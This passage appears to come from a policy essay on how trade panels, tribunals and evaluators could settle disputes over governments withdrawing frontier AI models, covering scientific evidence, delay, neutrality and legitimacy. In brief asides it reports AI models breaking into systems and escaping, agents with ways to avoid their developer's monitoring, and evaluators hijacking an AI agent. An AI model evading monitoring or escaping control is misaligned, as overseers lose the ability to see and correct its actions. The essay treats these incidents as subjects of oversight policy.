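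A's order would probably pass this review. Its tests found 12 break-ins in every 1,000 sessions, and a competent laboratory ran them. B would challenge the inference from the tests to the conclusion, for example by showing that the testers had switched off safeguards that paying customers can't switch off. A's threshold would be much harder to defend, because A never tested its own model and so has no reasoning that the panel could check for coherence.

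All of this assumes that a panel applying the TBT Agreement or the GATS would review A's science much as a panel applying the SPS Agreement would. *Worth Shopping Around?* (Downes, 2015) re-examines the common view among lawyers that the SPS Agreement demands more scientific evidence than the TBT Agreement does. Under any of these agreements, A would still need to give some reasoning, because a panel can't compare a withdrawal with a milder measure if A won't explain what the withdrawal is meant to achieve.

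### How other tribunals have handled science

Two judges of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, thought the Court handled *Pulp Mills* (2010) badly. Argentina claimed that a pulp mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between the two countries. Each side filed long scientific reports that contradicted the other's. Many of the scientists spoke in court as members of the legal teams, so nobody could question them as witnesses. The Court could have appointed its own experts but didn't. It compared the reports itself and found that Argentina hadn't proved the pollution. It also found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify a joint river commission of its plans.

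Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, mainly because they thought the Court couldn't weigh such evidence without experts. They also objected to judges taking scientific advice in private, since the parties can't challenge advice they never see. They cited the WTO as an example of better practice, though Walsh has criticized it.

The Court changed its approach in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia claimed that Japan was running a commercial hunt under a treaty exception for scientific research. Australia called two scientists and Japan called one. After they submitted written statements, lawyers for both sides and the judges questioned them in open court. Japan's expert told the Court that Japanese scientists hadn't always explained clearly how they arrived at the number of whales they needed.

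The judges examined whether the programme's design was reasonable given Japan's stated aims, without trying to decide what good whale research looks like. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales in total and no humpbacks, yet it maintained that the research was on course. Seeing that discrepancy didn't require training in biology. Australia won by twelve votes to four.

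*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) shows how a small country can draw on outside expertise. The tobacco company sued under an investment treaty, which lets foreign companies bring claims directly against a government. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette pack and had limited each brand to a single variety, because smokers tend to believe that "light" versions are safer. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its regional office for the Americas submitted written evidence supporting these measures.

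The tribunal accepted that Uruguay didn't have to do its own studies, since it could rely on the WHO's work and on an international treaty on tobacco control. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, disagreed about the limit on cigarette varieties. He saw little sign that officials had studied the limit before adopting it, and the treaty didn't require one.

If A is a small country, it would like to do the same and withdraw a model because a respected foreign institute had found it dangerous. *EC–Hormones* allows this too, because a measure may rest on a risk assessment by another government or an international organisation. But the WHO could draw on decades of research on smoking, while an assessment of a frontier model is often a few weeks old and may not hold for the next version.

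### What evidence about a frontier model looks like

Most of the evidence will come from evaluations, in which testers give a model the same kind of task many times and count the outcomes. These counts can easily mislead. Suppose B's expert runs the model 200 times with its safeguards on and sees no break-ins. If the safeguards work as B claims and the true break-in rate is 3 in 1,000, the expert would see none about 55% of the time. If the safeguards do nothing and the rate is still 12 in 1,000, the expert would see none about 9% of the time. The result therefore supports B's claim but is far from proving it.

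A strict standard needs far more testing. If A accepts 10 break-ins in 100,000 sessions, the rate must be below 1 in 10,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* trials produce no break-ins, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The expert would therefore need around 30,000 runs with no break-ins. At €20 a run, that costs €600,000, which is probably more than a panel can afford, though a frontier developer could pay it.

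The results also depend on the test's setup, including what tools the model had, how long it ran and whether it could detect that it was being tested. Two honest laboratories could report 12 and 3 break-ins per 1,000 for the same model. A panel would need an expert to explain the difference before it could ask whether A's reasoning was coherent.

Incident reports are persuasive because they cover real events, but the developer usually writes them and can only report what it noticed. Judges also can't work out from these reports how often incidents happen without knowing the total number of sessions.

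Internal logs can show what happened in an incident, such as whether A's testers had left a connection open. The model's weights are even more useful, because an independent laboratory could use them to run the tests again. B's developer holds the weights of the withdrawn model, and A's developers hold those of the 95-unit model. Each government would therefore be asking the panel to examine evidence held in the other country.

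A panel can ask for all of it. The Appellate Body decided in *Canada–Aircraft* that governments have a legal duty to answer such requests "promptly and fully", and a panel may draw conclusions from a refusal. But it can't fine anyone or send inspectors, as the European Commission can. In *Canada–Aircraft*, Canada withheld information, the panel drew no conclusion from this, and the Appellate Body did not overturn the panel's decision.

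Trade secrets make this harder. A panel must keep confidential material secret, but companies often want more protection. In one copyright arbitration, an American organisation that collects music royalties offered its data on condition that its lawyers could check any public document first. The arbitrators refused to use the data because the condition might have covered their own decision.

*EC–Hormones* contains a worse example. The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of for MGA, one of the six hormones, because these were confidential. This left the panel with almost no evidence about MGA. It found that the EU had no risk assessment for the hormone, and the Appellate Body upheld the finding, so the countries that withheld evidence won the point. B's developer could try something similar by withholding its logs while B complained that A's assessment was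 thin. A is in a stronger position than the EU was because its regulator tested the model itself, which is a good reason for a country to require testing before a model goes on sale.

### Rulings that come after the model is gone

*EC–Biotech* is a strong warning about how long a technical dispute can take. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about European restrictions on genetically modified crops. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* explains that they challenged a general halt to approvals, delays to particular products and bans by individual member states.

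The WTO agreed to a panel in August 2003, but the panelists weren't in place until March 2004. They questioned their scientific experts in February 2005 and published their report in September 2006. WTO members adopted it on 21 November 2006, 42 months into the process and without an appeal, and the EU then got another year to comply. The panel took 31 months to do a job that the rules limit to nine, and it didn't examine whether the crops were safe.

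Suppose a developer releases a new frontier model every four months. The table uses that interval to measure how long each case in this section took, from the first formal step to the decision.

| Case | Began | Decided | Months | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EC–Asbestos* | May 1998 | March 2001 | 34 | 8 |
| *EC–Biotech* | May 2003 | November 2006 | 42 | 10 |
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | May 2010 | March 2014 | 46 | 11 |
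| *Pulp Mills* | May 2006 | April 2010 | 47 | 11 |
| *Costa Rica–Avocados* | March 2017 | April 2022 | 61 | 15 |
| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* | February 2010 | July 2016 | 77 | 19 |

Even a panel that met the nine-month limit would not report until two successor models had come out. The WTO's rules ask panels to aim for three months in urgent cases, including those about perishable goods, and B could argue that a frontier model loses its value about as quickly. But in *Costa Rica–Avocados*, a dispute about fresh avocados, Mexico requested consultations on 8 March 2017 and the panel report came out in 2022 (WTO, 2022). Part of that delay was Mexico's own, since it didn't ask for a panel until late 2018.

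A WTO panel also can't suspend A's order during the case. The International Court of Justice can order temporary measures, but it refused Argentina's request for them in *Pulp Mills*. The mill opened in 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

The withdrawal case also changes over time. Suppose the largest model made in A doubles in size every year and had 95 units when A withdrew B's model. It would have 190 units a year later and 760 after three years, so A's developers would have to take the test from their next model onwards. By the time a ruling arrived after 42 months, the threshold would have stopped favouring them years earlier, and A could tell the panel that there was nothing left to complain about.

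A could keep the advantage only by raising the threshold as its companies grew, to 200 units, then 400, then 800. That would give B much better evidence than it had at the start, because a threshold that always stays just above the best domestic model is hard to explain on safety grounds. A long case can therefore help expose a protectionist rule if the government keeps adjusting it. It helps very little when the government needs the rule for only a few months, which may be long enough for its own developer to win the customers.

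### Whether deference solves the problem

A fairly attractive answer to most of these difficulties is for panels to defer to the government that made the rule. A panel that only checks whether the government's reasoning is coherent and its sources are respectable doesn't need to know how a frontier model works, so it needs fewer experts and can finish sooner. The decision also stays with a government that voters can remove. And a panel that wrongly overrules a safety measure may do more damage than one that wrongly upholds it, especially if the harm can't be undone.

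One objection is that a protectionist government can also write a coherent assessment. Suppose five good laboratories test B's model. Four find about 3 break-ins in 1,000 sessions and one finds 12. A relies on the laboratory that found 12 and withdraws the model. The 2008 standard allows this if that laboratory is respected and its methods are sound. A might be sensibly cautious, or it might have picked the number that suited its industry, and the panel can't tell which from the assessment.

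A court can often tell whether a government is acting out of caution by looking at how it treats similar risks elsewhere. If the government follows the strictest laboratory for a foreign model but consults no laboratory about its own, caution doesn't explain the difference. The judges in *Whaling* worked in roughly this way, comparing Japan's programme with its stated aims instead of arguing about whale biology. Courts therefore don't need to defer to a government on whether it treats similar risks alike, but this gives them little reason not to defer on how large a risk is.

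Deference also requires an assessment to defer to. If a government gave no details of its concern, as Anthropic said happened with the US order in June, a panel would have no reasoning to check. Even a very lenient review would therefore put some pressure on governments to write down why they acted.

Comparing two models can be difficult. Developer A might answer that its 95-unit model can't use outside tools and so can't break into anything, or that size matters because dangerous skills appear suddenly at around 100 units. Either technical claim could be true. A panel that deferred to A on these claims would approve the threshold, so it needs experts who can run the same tests on both models. A could still refuse to hand over its model, and the panel would then have to decide how much to infer from the refusal.

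## Neutrality: bodies with a stake in the outcome

A body is neutral in a dispute if neither it nor its decision-makers stand to gain or lose from the outcome. The stake is often money, but it can also be a career, a reputation or a minister's promise to voters. The experts who could test both models for the panel may also have a stake in the results.

Neutrality is different from independence, which depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people deciding. A judge with a job for life who owns shares in B's developer is independent but not neutral. An engineer at the trade ministry of a country that makes no frontier models may be neutral between A and B, even though a minister can dismiss the engineer at any time. Independence matters mainly because losing it gives people a stake in the outcome, as when a tester wants to please whoever renews the contract. Expertise doesn't make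 people neutral either, since someone who knows how a model works can still have an interest in it.

The people who know frontier models best mostly work for the developers or depend on them for money or access. Finding out what a model's training rewarded, or what its monitors missed, requires unreleased versions, training records and internal logs, all of which the developer owns. Outsiders can see this material by taking a job at the company, getting its permission or using legal powers like the European Commission's, but only legal powers leave them independent of the developer. A forum therefore often has to choose between experts who know the model but have a stake in the outcome and independent experts who know less about it.

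### Scientists who reviewed their own work

In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a choice of this kind in *US–Continued Suspension*, the later dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, and in a twin case against Canada. Two of the six scientists advising the panel, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped evaluate the hormones for a joint United Nations expert committee. The committee considered the hormones safe if farmers used them properly, but the EU disagreed in its newer assessment and criticised the committee's approach. When the panel asked its scientists whether the EU's assessment was sound, it was in effect asking Boisseau and Boobis whether their own earlier work had been wrong.

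The EU objected to both. The panel kept them because they had helped write the committee's evaluations and could explain that work well. WTO rules require experts to disclose anything likely to raise "justifiable doubts" about their independence or impartiality, and the Appellate Body held that the panel had denied the EU a fair process by consulting these two. The ruling did not require proof that either scientist was dishonest. On a sensible reading, a panel may still ask such people what their evaluation did and why, but their independence comes into doubt when it asks them to judge a rival evaluation.

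The same reasoning would exclude some of the best evaluators from a dispute about a frontier model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is among the most experienced. METR lists among its 2026 work pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. If the model in the withdrawal case were one of those two models, and METR had reported few concerns before its release, METR's staff could hardly be neutral about a test by A that found 12 break-ins in 1,000 sessions. Testing a model gives an evaluator earlier findings to defend, so a laboratory that tests every major model will have this problem in every dispute.

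### Agencies that promote what they police

An agency's own statute can also give it a stake in the outcome. In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In the early 1970s the commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its coolant. The hearings revealed that some of the agency's safety researchers doubted its standards. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and promotion to another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

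Many of the old commission's regulators moved to the new one in the split. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the new agency regulated.

Offshore oil regulation followed a similar path, but the accident was worse. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. Within weeks, the Interior Secretary ordered the agency to be broken up, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. All of them still answered to the secretary, so the conflict between revenue and safety moved up to that position.

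Corruption played some part in the agency's failings. In 2008, investigators found that staff in one revenue office had accepted gifts from oil companies. But responsibility for both revenue and safety can distort honest decisions too. Former directors told the national commission on the spill that revenue questions took up most of their time. Prevented accidents, unlike monthly revenue, don't show up in the accounts.

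### Where today's AI agencies sit

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Its technical work is good. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI staff found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI chose to publish this example, and CAISI did the testing under a voluntary agreement that the company could end.

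CAISI cannot order a model off the market, so it has no double mandate in the strict sense. But when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If B were the United States, CAISI could be testing the withdrawn model while helping to argue that A's rule was unnecessary. A would have good reason to distrust CAISI's results, even if they were correct.

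The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department. Some of its units enforce the AI Act, and others support European AI companies. Commissioner Virkkunen, who oversees the Office, is also responsible for "tech sovereignty", the EU's effort to rely less on foreign technology. An American developer could reasonably suspect that a fine would serve that effort as well as enforce the Act. There is also pressure to go easier on American developers, because the Commission runs the EU's trade policy and has to deal with American tariff threats. These opposing pressures don't make the Office neutral, because nobody knows which is stronger at a given time.

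Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants AI companies to invest in the country. In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute has no power to block a model, which limits the damage a bias could do.

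In the withdrawal case neither government's laboratory would be neutral, but a third country's might be. A small country with a good testing institute and no frontier developer would have little reason to favour either side, unless it exported a lot to one of them. The institute would still need access to both models, and under voluntary agreements the developers would decide whether to grant it.

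### Who writes the standards

A committee's interests can shape a standard long before anyone disputes it. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, drafts the technical standards that will explain how companies can meet parts of the AI Act. Its global counterpart is Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), run jointly by ISO and IEC.

Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat. Civil society representatives spoke for consumers, trade unions, small businesses and a few nonprofits, such as the children's rights group 5Rights. Other civil society groups, such as the research group SaferAI, came as members of national delegations.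 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in early 2025 that about 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

ISO lists the countries that take part in SC 42 but not the experts' employers. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee's first chair worked at the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post. The cost of attending also affects who takes part. ETUC reported that none of the newsletter's contributors could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person.

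The way JTC 21 handled its delays is better evidence of corporate influence than the companies' majority of seats, since national bodies vote on the drafts and engineers from rival companies often disagree. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 the board that oversees the committee asked it to let small groups of "already active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts. The board also allowed publication without a final formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair drew up a plan to meet their concerns. The shortage therefore gave more influence to the experts who were already active, who are more likely to have employers that pay for their time.

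There are checks on how AI standards are drafted. The Commission assesses each draft before it goes out for public comment, and it found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. In 2025 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts AI standards. Outsiders still find it hard to follow the drafting because the projects are confidential until the public comment stage.

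If A took its 100-unit threshold from a standard, it would present the number as the work of neutral engineers. B should then find out who sat on the standards committee, who proposed the number and whether anyone proposed 80.

### Evaluators on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators are supposed to know what insiders know while remaining neutral. In September 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's models, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs both expertise and independence, so it cannot own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

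The contracts differ a great deal, and one evaluator, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes much of what OpenAI agreed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of models.

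| Evaluator and developer | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
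| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Its own report, with redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

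The ban on publishing about internal models is serious because the OpenAI models that escaped in July were unreleased. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but publish only those about released models. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

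Apollo Research's contract lets it talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. Employees may still hesitate to talk, since OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers over how they handled sensitive information, though the three dispute the company's account.

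Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not leave so many choices to the company. The article is right about control, but some of OpenAI's restrictions have ordinary reasons. A company has to protect trade secrets, and publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. A delay also helps a company that would prefer to announce a problem and its solution together.

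Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, is in that tier, so its right to publish is weaker than Transluce's at OpenAI. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty as an evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which has a large partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Faculty would probably fail that condition.

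### Who pays the evaluators

The letter allows developers to pay for evaluations as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators disagree about fees. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

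Evaluators that refuse fees can still have ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. METR's rule on donations covers employees but not investors. Under METR's own test, a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators would pass.

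Future rewards are harder to regulate than current ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the developer during the evaluation and fears that a harsh report would end the offer and any later invitations. The evaluators' own independence standard, AEF-1, checks employment but, according to Bak-Coleman, misses pending offers and recent jobs. It also can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. For example, METR's work at Anthropic continues only as long as Anthropic allows it.

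A developer could make the opposite complaint, that an evaluator could gain from alarming findings. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months in 2026, partly to investigate AI incidents and assess risks, and donors presumably give more when they think the risks are serious.

The record so far doesn't suggest that evaluators simply please the companies. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several ways for OpenAI's agents to avoid its monitoring, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. A panel relying on such work would need the longer report.

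### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy, because it keeps every expert available. In its article on OpenAI, Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued the company. Readers who know this can be more sceptical, but they can't tell how much more sceptical to be. In a Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, cited by Bak-Coleman, studies paid for by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. On most of the usual checks of method, the sponsored studies looked no worse. This should worry a WTO panel, which mostly asks whether a study comes from a respected source and uses sound methods.

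Recusal means that a person with a stake in a decision stands aside, which removes their knowledge as well as their bias. When a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has a conflict of interest, its lawyers may recommend telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusal. Their choice depends partly on how serious the conflict is and on whether reasonable alternative reviewers exist. This is practical, but it makes the rules weakest in fields with few experts, such as frontier AI.

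Under a levy, companies pay for oversight without choosing who does it. American nuclear operators pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and they must keep paying even if an inspector finds a crack. Suppose A charged developers 0.1% of their sales there and used the money to hire evaluators. A developer with sales of €2 billion would pay €2 million a year whatever the evaluators found. The evaluators would be independent of the developer, but A's regulator would choose them, and A also has a stake in the outcome.

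To prevent that, the panel could choose laboratories at random. Suppose, as before, that if five good laboratories tested B's model, four would find about 3 break-ins in 1,000 sessions and one would find 12. Even if all five were honest, the developer would hire one of the four and A would hire the fifth. If the panel draws three of the five at random and takes the middle result, it will always get about 3. The fifth laboratory might still be right, perhaps because it gave the model better tools, so the panel should publish all three results and ask the laboratories to explain any difference.

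Rotating appointments stop inspectors from growing too close to a company, but new inspectors take time to become useful. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners, and argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. If those six also had to leave every year, they would spend much of it learning the company's systems. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

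Creating a separate safety agency is worthwhile because it frees the regulator from the duty to promote the industry. But in AI, the agency would still have to hire mostly from the developers. It would also have its own reason to favor caution, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for keeping a useful product off the market. Such an agency may treat competing companies equally and still not be neutral between safety and commercial interests.

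The main objection to strict neutrality rules is that they leave nobody who knows the subject. In *US–Continued Suspension*, a WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef, the parties objected to nearly every available scientist. The hormones were decades old and thousands of toxicologists could read the studies, while far fewer people have trained a frontier model or spent months testing one.

The objection is strongest for fact-finding, but experts with a stake do the least harm there because others can check their work. The developer's engineers can explain its logs in open session, and a laboratory with no stake can rerun the test. In *Whaling*, Japan's own expert made an awkward concession when the other side questioned him. Nobody can rerun a judgement about whether the remaining risk justifies the cost, so the people making it must have no stake in the outcome. They also need much less technical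 knowledge, as long as someone has properly explained the facts to them.

Questioning by the other side exposes only the biases that the two sides don't share. Developers A and B would each gladly help the panel find faults in the other's model. But both would lose money under a strict standard for everyone, so neither has much reason to tell the panel that both models are unsafe. At least one of the panel's experts should therefore come from outside the industry, even if that person needs an extra month to learn how the models work.

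## Legitimacy: who authorised the body and who has a voice

Even if A and B found three judges with no stake in the withdrawal case and an honest laboratory to advise them, A could still object that nobody in A had agreed to let the judges decide how much risk its public should bear. This objection concerns the judges' legitimacy, so better tests wouldn't resolve it.

### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalising those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. This belief matters in practice because international bodies depend on public support in democracies, but it can be mistaken.

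A body can be obeyed without being legitimate. Anthropic obeyed the US order in June because the government could enforce it, and customers abroad lost the models because of a decision they had no part in. A useful test of legitimacy is whether the losing side has a reason to comply even when it thinks the decision is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason. Members of a club have one if they agreed to follow its rules, even rules they dislike. If A would lift its withdrawal order only when it agreed with the panel, it would be treating the panel's ruling as advice.

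Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest explanation of an international body's right to rule, which is that states consented to it, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy has little choice about joining the WTO, and voters have almost no influence left by the time their authority reaches an international official. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A world democracy might not, but the conditions for one don't exist.

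Their own standard normally requires a legitimate body to have the continuing consent of democratic states, and adds criteria for how the body behaves. The body must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim to rule weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Its conduct must also roughly match its own procedures and goals. A body that meets more of these criteria, and meets them more fully, has a stronger claim.

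Outsiders often can't tell whether a body meets the criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to give public reasons for its controversial decisions and to let outsiders challenge its goals and the choice of people it answers to. Their example of the wrong kind of accountability is the World Bank, which has traditionally answered mainly to its biggest donors.

The American complaint about the WTO's Appellate Body fits this standard well. If the Appellate Body did invent obligations that members never accepted, it departed from its own procedures and lost some of its claim to rule. But the dispute system also provides much less benefit than it promised when any loser can block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, and the United States caused that problem.

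The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy that a body earns from participation, by giving the people it affects a say, and legitimacy it earns from results, by solving their problems. Many people accept an unelected central bank because it keeps prices stable. These two sources of legitimacy conflict for frontier models. Very few countries can evaluate such a model, so the body likely to produce the best results may be the one with the fewest members.

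### When a standard has legal force

Trade law gives some standards a legal advantage that depends partly on who was allowed to help write them. Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complaining country has to rebut the presumption. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their regulations on such standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. A standards committee's decisions can therefore affect trade disputes that begin years later.

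Suppose an international standard required a break-in test for every model above 100 units and A copied it into law. B would find it harder to argue that the test restricts trade more than necessary, because the panel would start from the presumption that it doesn't. That presumption covers only the aims that the agreement names, such as national security and human safety, so A would have to show that its law serves one of them. It doesn't cover discrimination, so B could still argue that the threshold favours A's companies. A would also lose the presumption if the panel treated the model as a service, because the GATS contains no equivalent.

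*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. If all of them counted, each government could find one to suit its law.

The TBT Committee tried to prevent this in 2000 by agreeing six principles for developing international standards:

1. Transparency: the standards body publishes its plans and drafts in time for others to comment.
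2. Openness: the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join, without discrimination, and take part at every stage.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers a real need and, where possible, regulates how a product performs instead of how its maker designed it.
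5. Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
6. Development: developing countries get help to take part.

The fourth principle is awkward for A, because a limit on training computation concerns how a developer built a model. A limit on break-ins in testing would fit the principle much better.

In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body relied on the principles. The United States allowed a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna only under conditions that shut out most Mexican tuna, because Mexico's fleet caught tuna by encircling the dolphins that swim above them. Mexico argued that the US should have used the definition in a regional dolphin agreement that both countries belonged to. That definition allowed the label if independent observers saw no dolphins killed or seriously injured. The panel accepted it as a relevant international standard.

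The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the regional agreement was not open to all WTO members. New countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico described the invitation as a formality, but the Appellate Body was not convinced. The United States still lost the case because its label discriminated against Mexican tuna.

The ruling stops a few like-minded governments from writing a standard and then using it against everyone else. But the Appellate Body had held in *EC–Sardines* (2002) that an international standard need not rest on consensus. A standard adopted over the objections of nearly half a body's members can therefore still count as international if the body is open to everyone.

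### Two narrow votes on food

Nearly every country belongs to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body, and each has one vote. The Commission tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. It has twice decided sensitive questions by majority vote.

This rule did little harm while governments could decline to accept a Codex standard. The SPS Agreement, which took effect in January 1995, names Codex and presumes that a food safety measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. Six months later the commission voted by secret ballot on standards for growth hormones in beef, which it had rejected in 1991, and adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The voting rule had not changed, but the result now mattered at the WTO, where the United States began its case against Europe's hormone ban the following January.

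The second vote, in 2012, was about ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The commission adopted limits on its residues in meat by 69 votes to 67, again with seven abstentions. The EU, China and Russia had opposed the limits. In both votes, the winners were less than half of the governments taking part, with 33 of 69 in 1995 and 69 of 143 in 2012.

There is a reasonable case for letting such votes bind the losers, because any voting rule will sometimes produce close results and the governments knew the rule when they joined. The alternative is consensus, which lets one government block all the others, as the United States has done with appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Governments that comply only with votes they agree with are not treating the vote itself as a reason to comply.

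The case against majority voting by governments seems stronger the more safety policy is involved. Governments first accepted majority voting for standards that they were free to ignore. A majority of governments also may not represent a majority of people, since a country of 400,000 has the same vote as China and some governments don't answer to their own citizens.

The best argument comes from the purpose of the presumption. If nearly every country agrees on a standard, a government that follows it is unlikely to be hiding protectionism, and one that demands more looks a little suspicious. After a vote of 69 to 67, following the standard still gives little reason for suspicion, because 69 governments thought the limits were adequate, but neither does demanding more, because 67 governments shared the stricter view. A narrow vote should therefore protect a government that follows the standard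 without counting against one that goes further.

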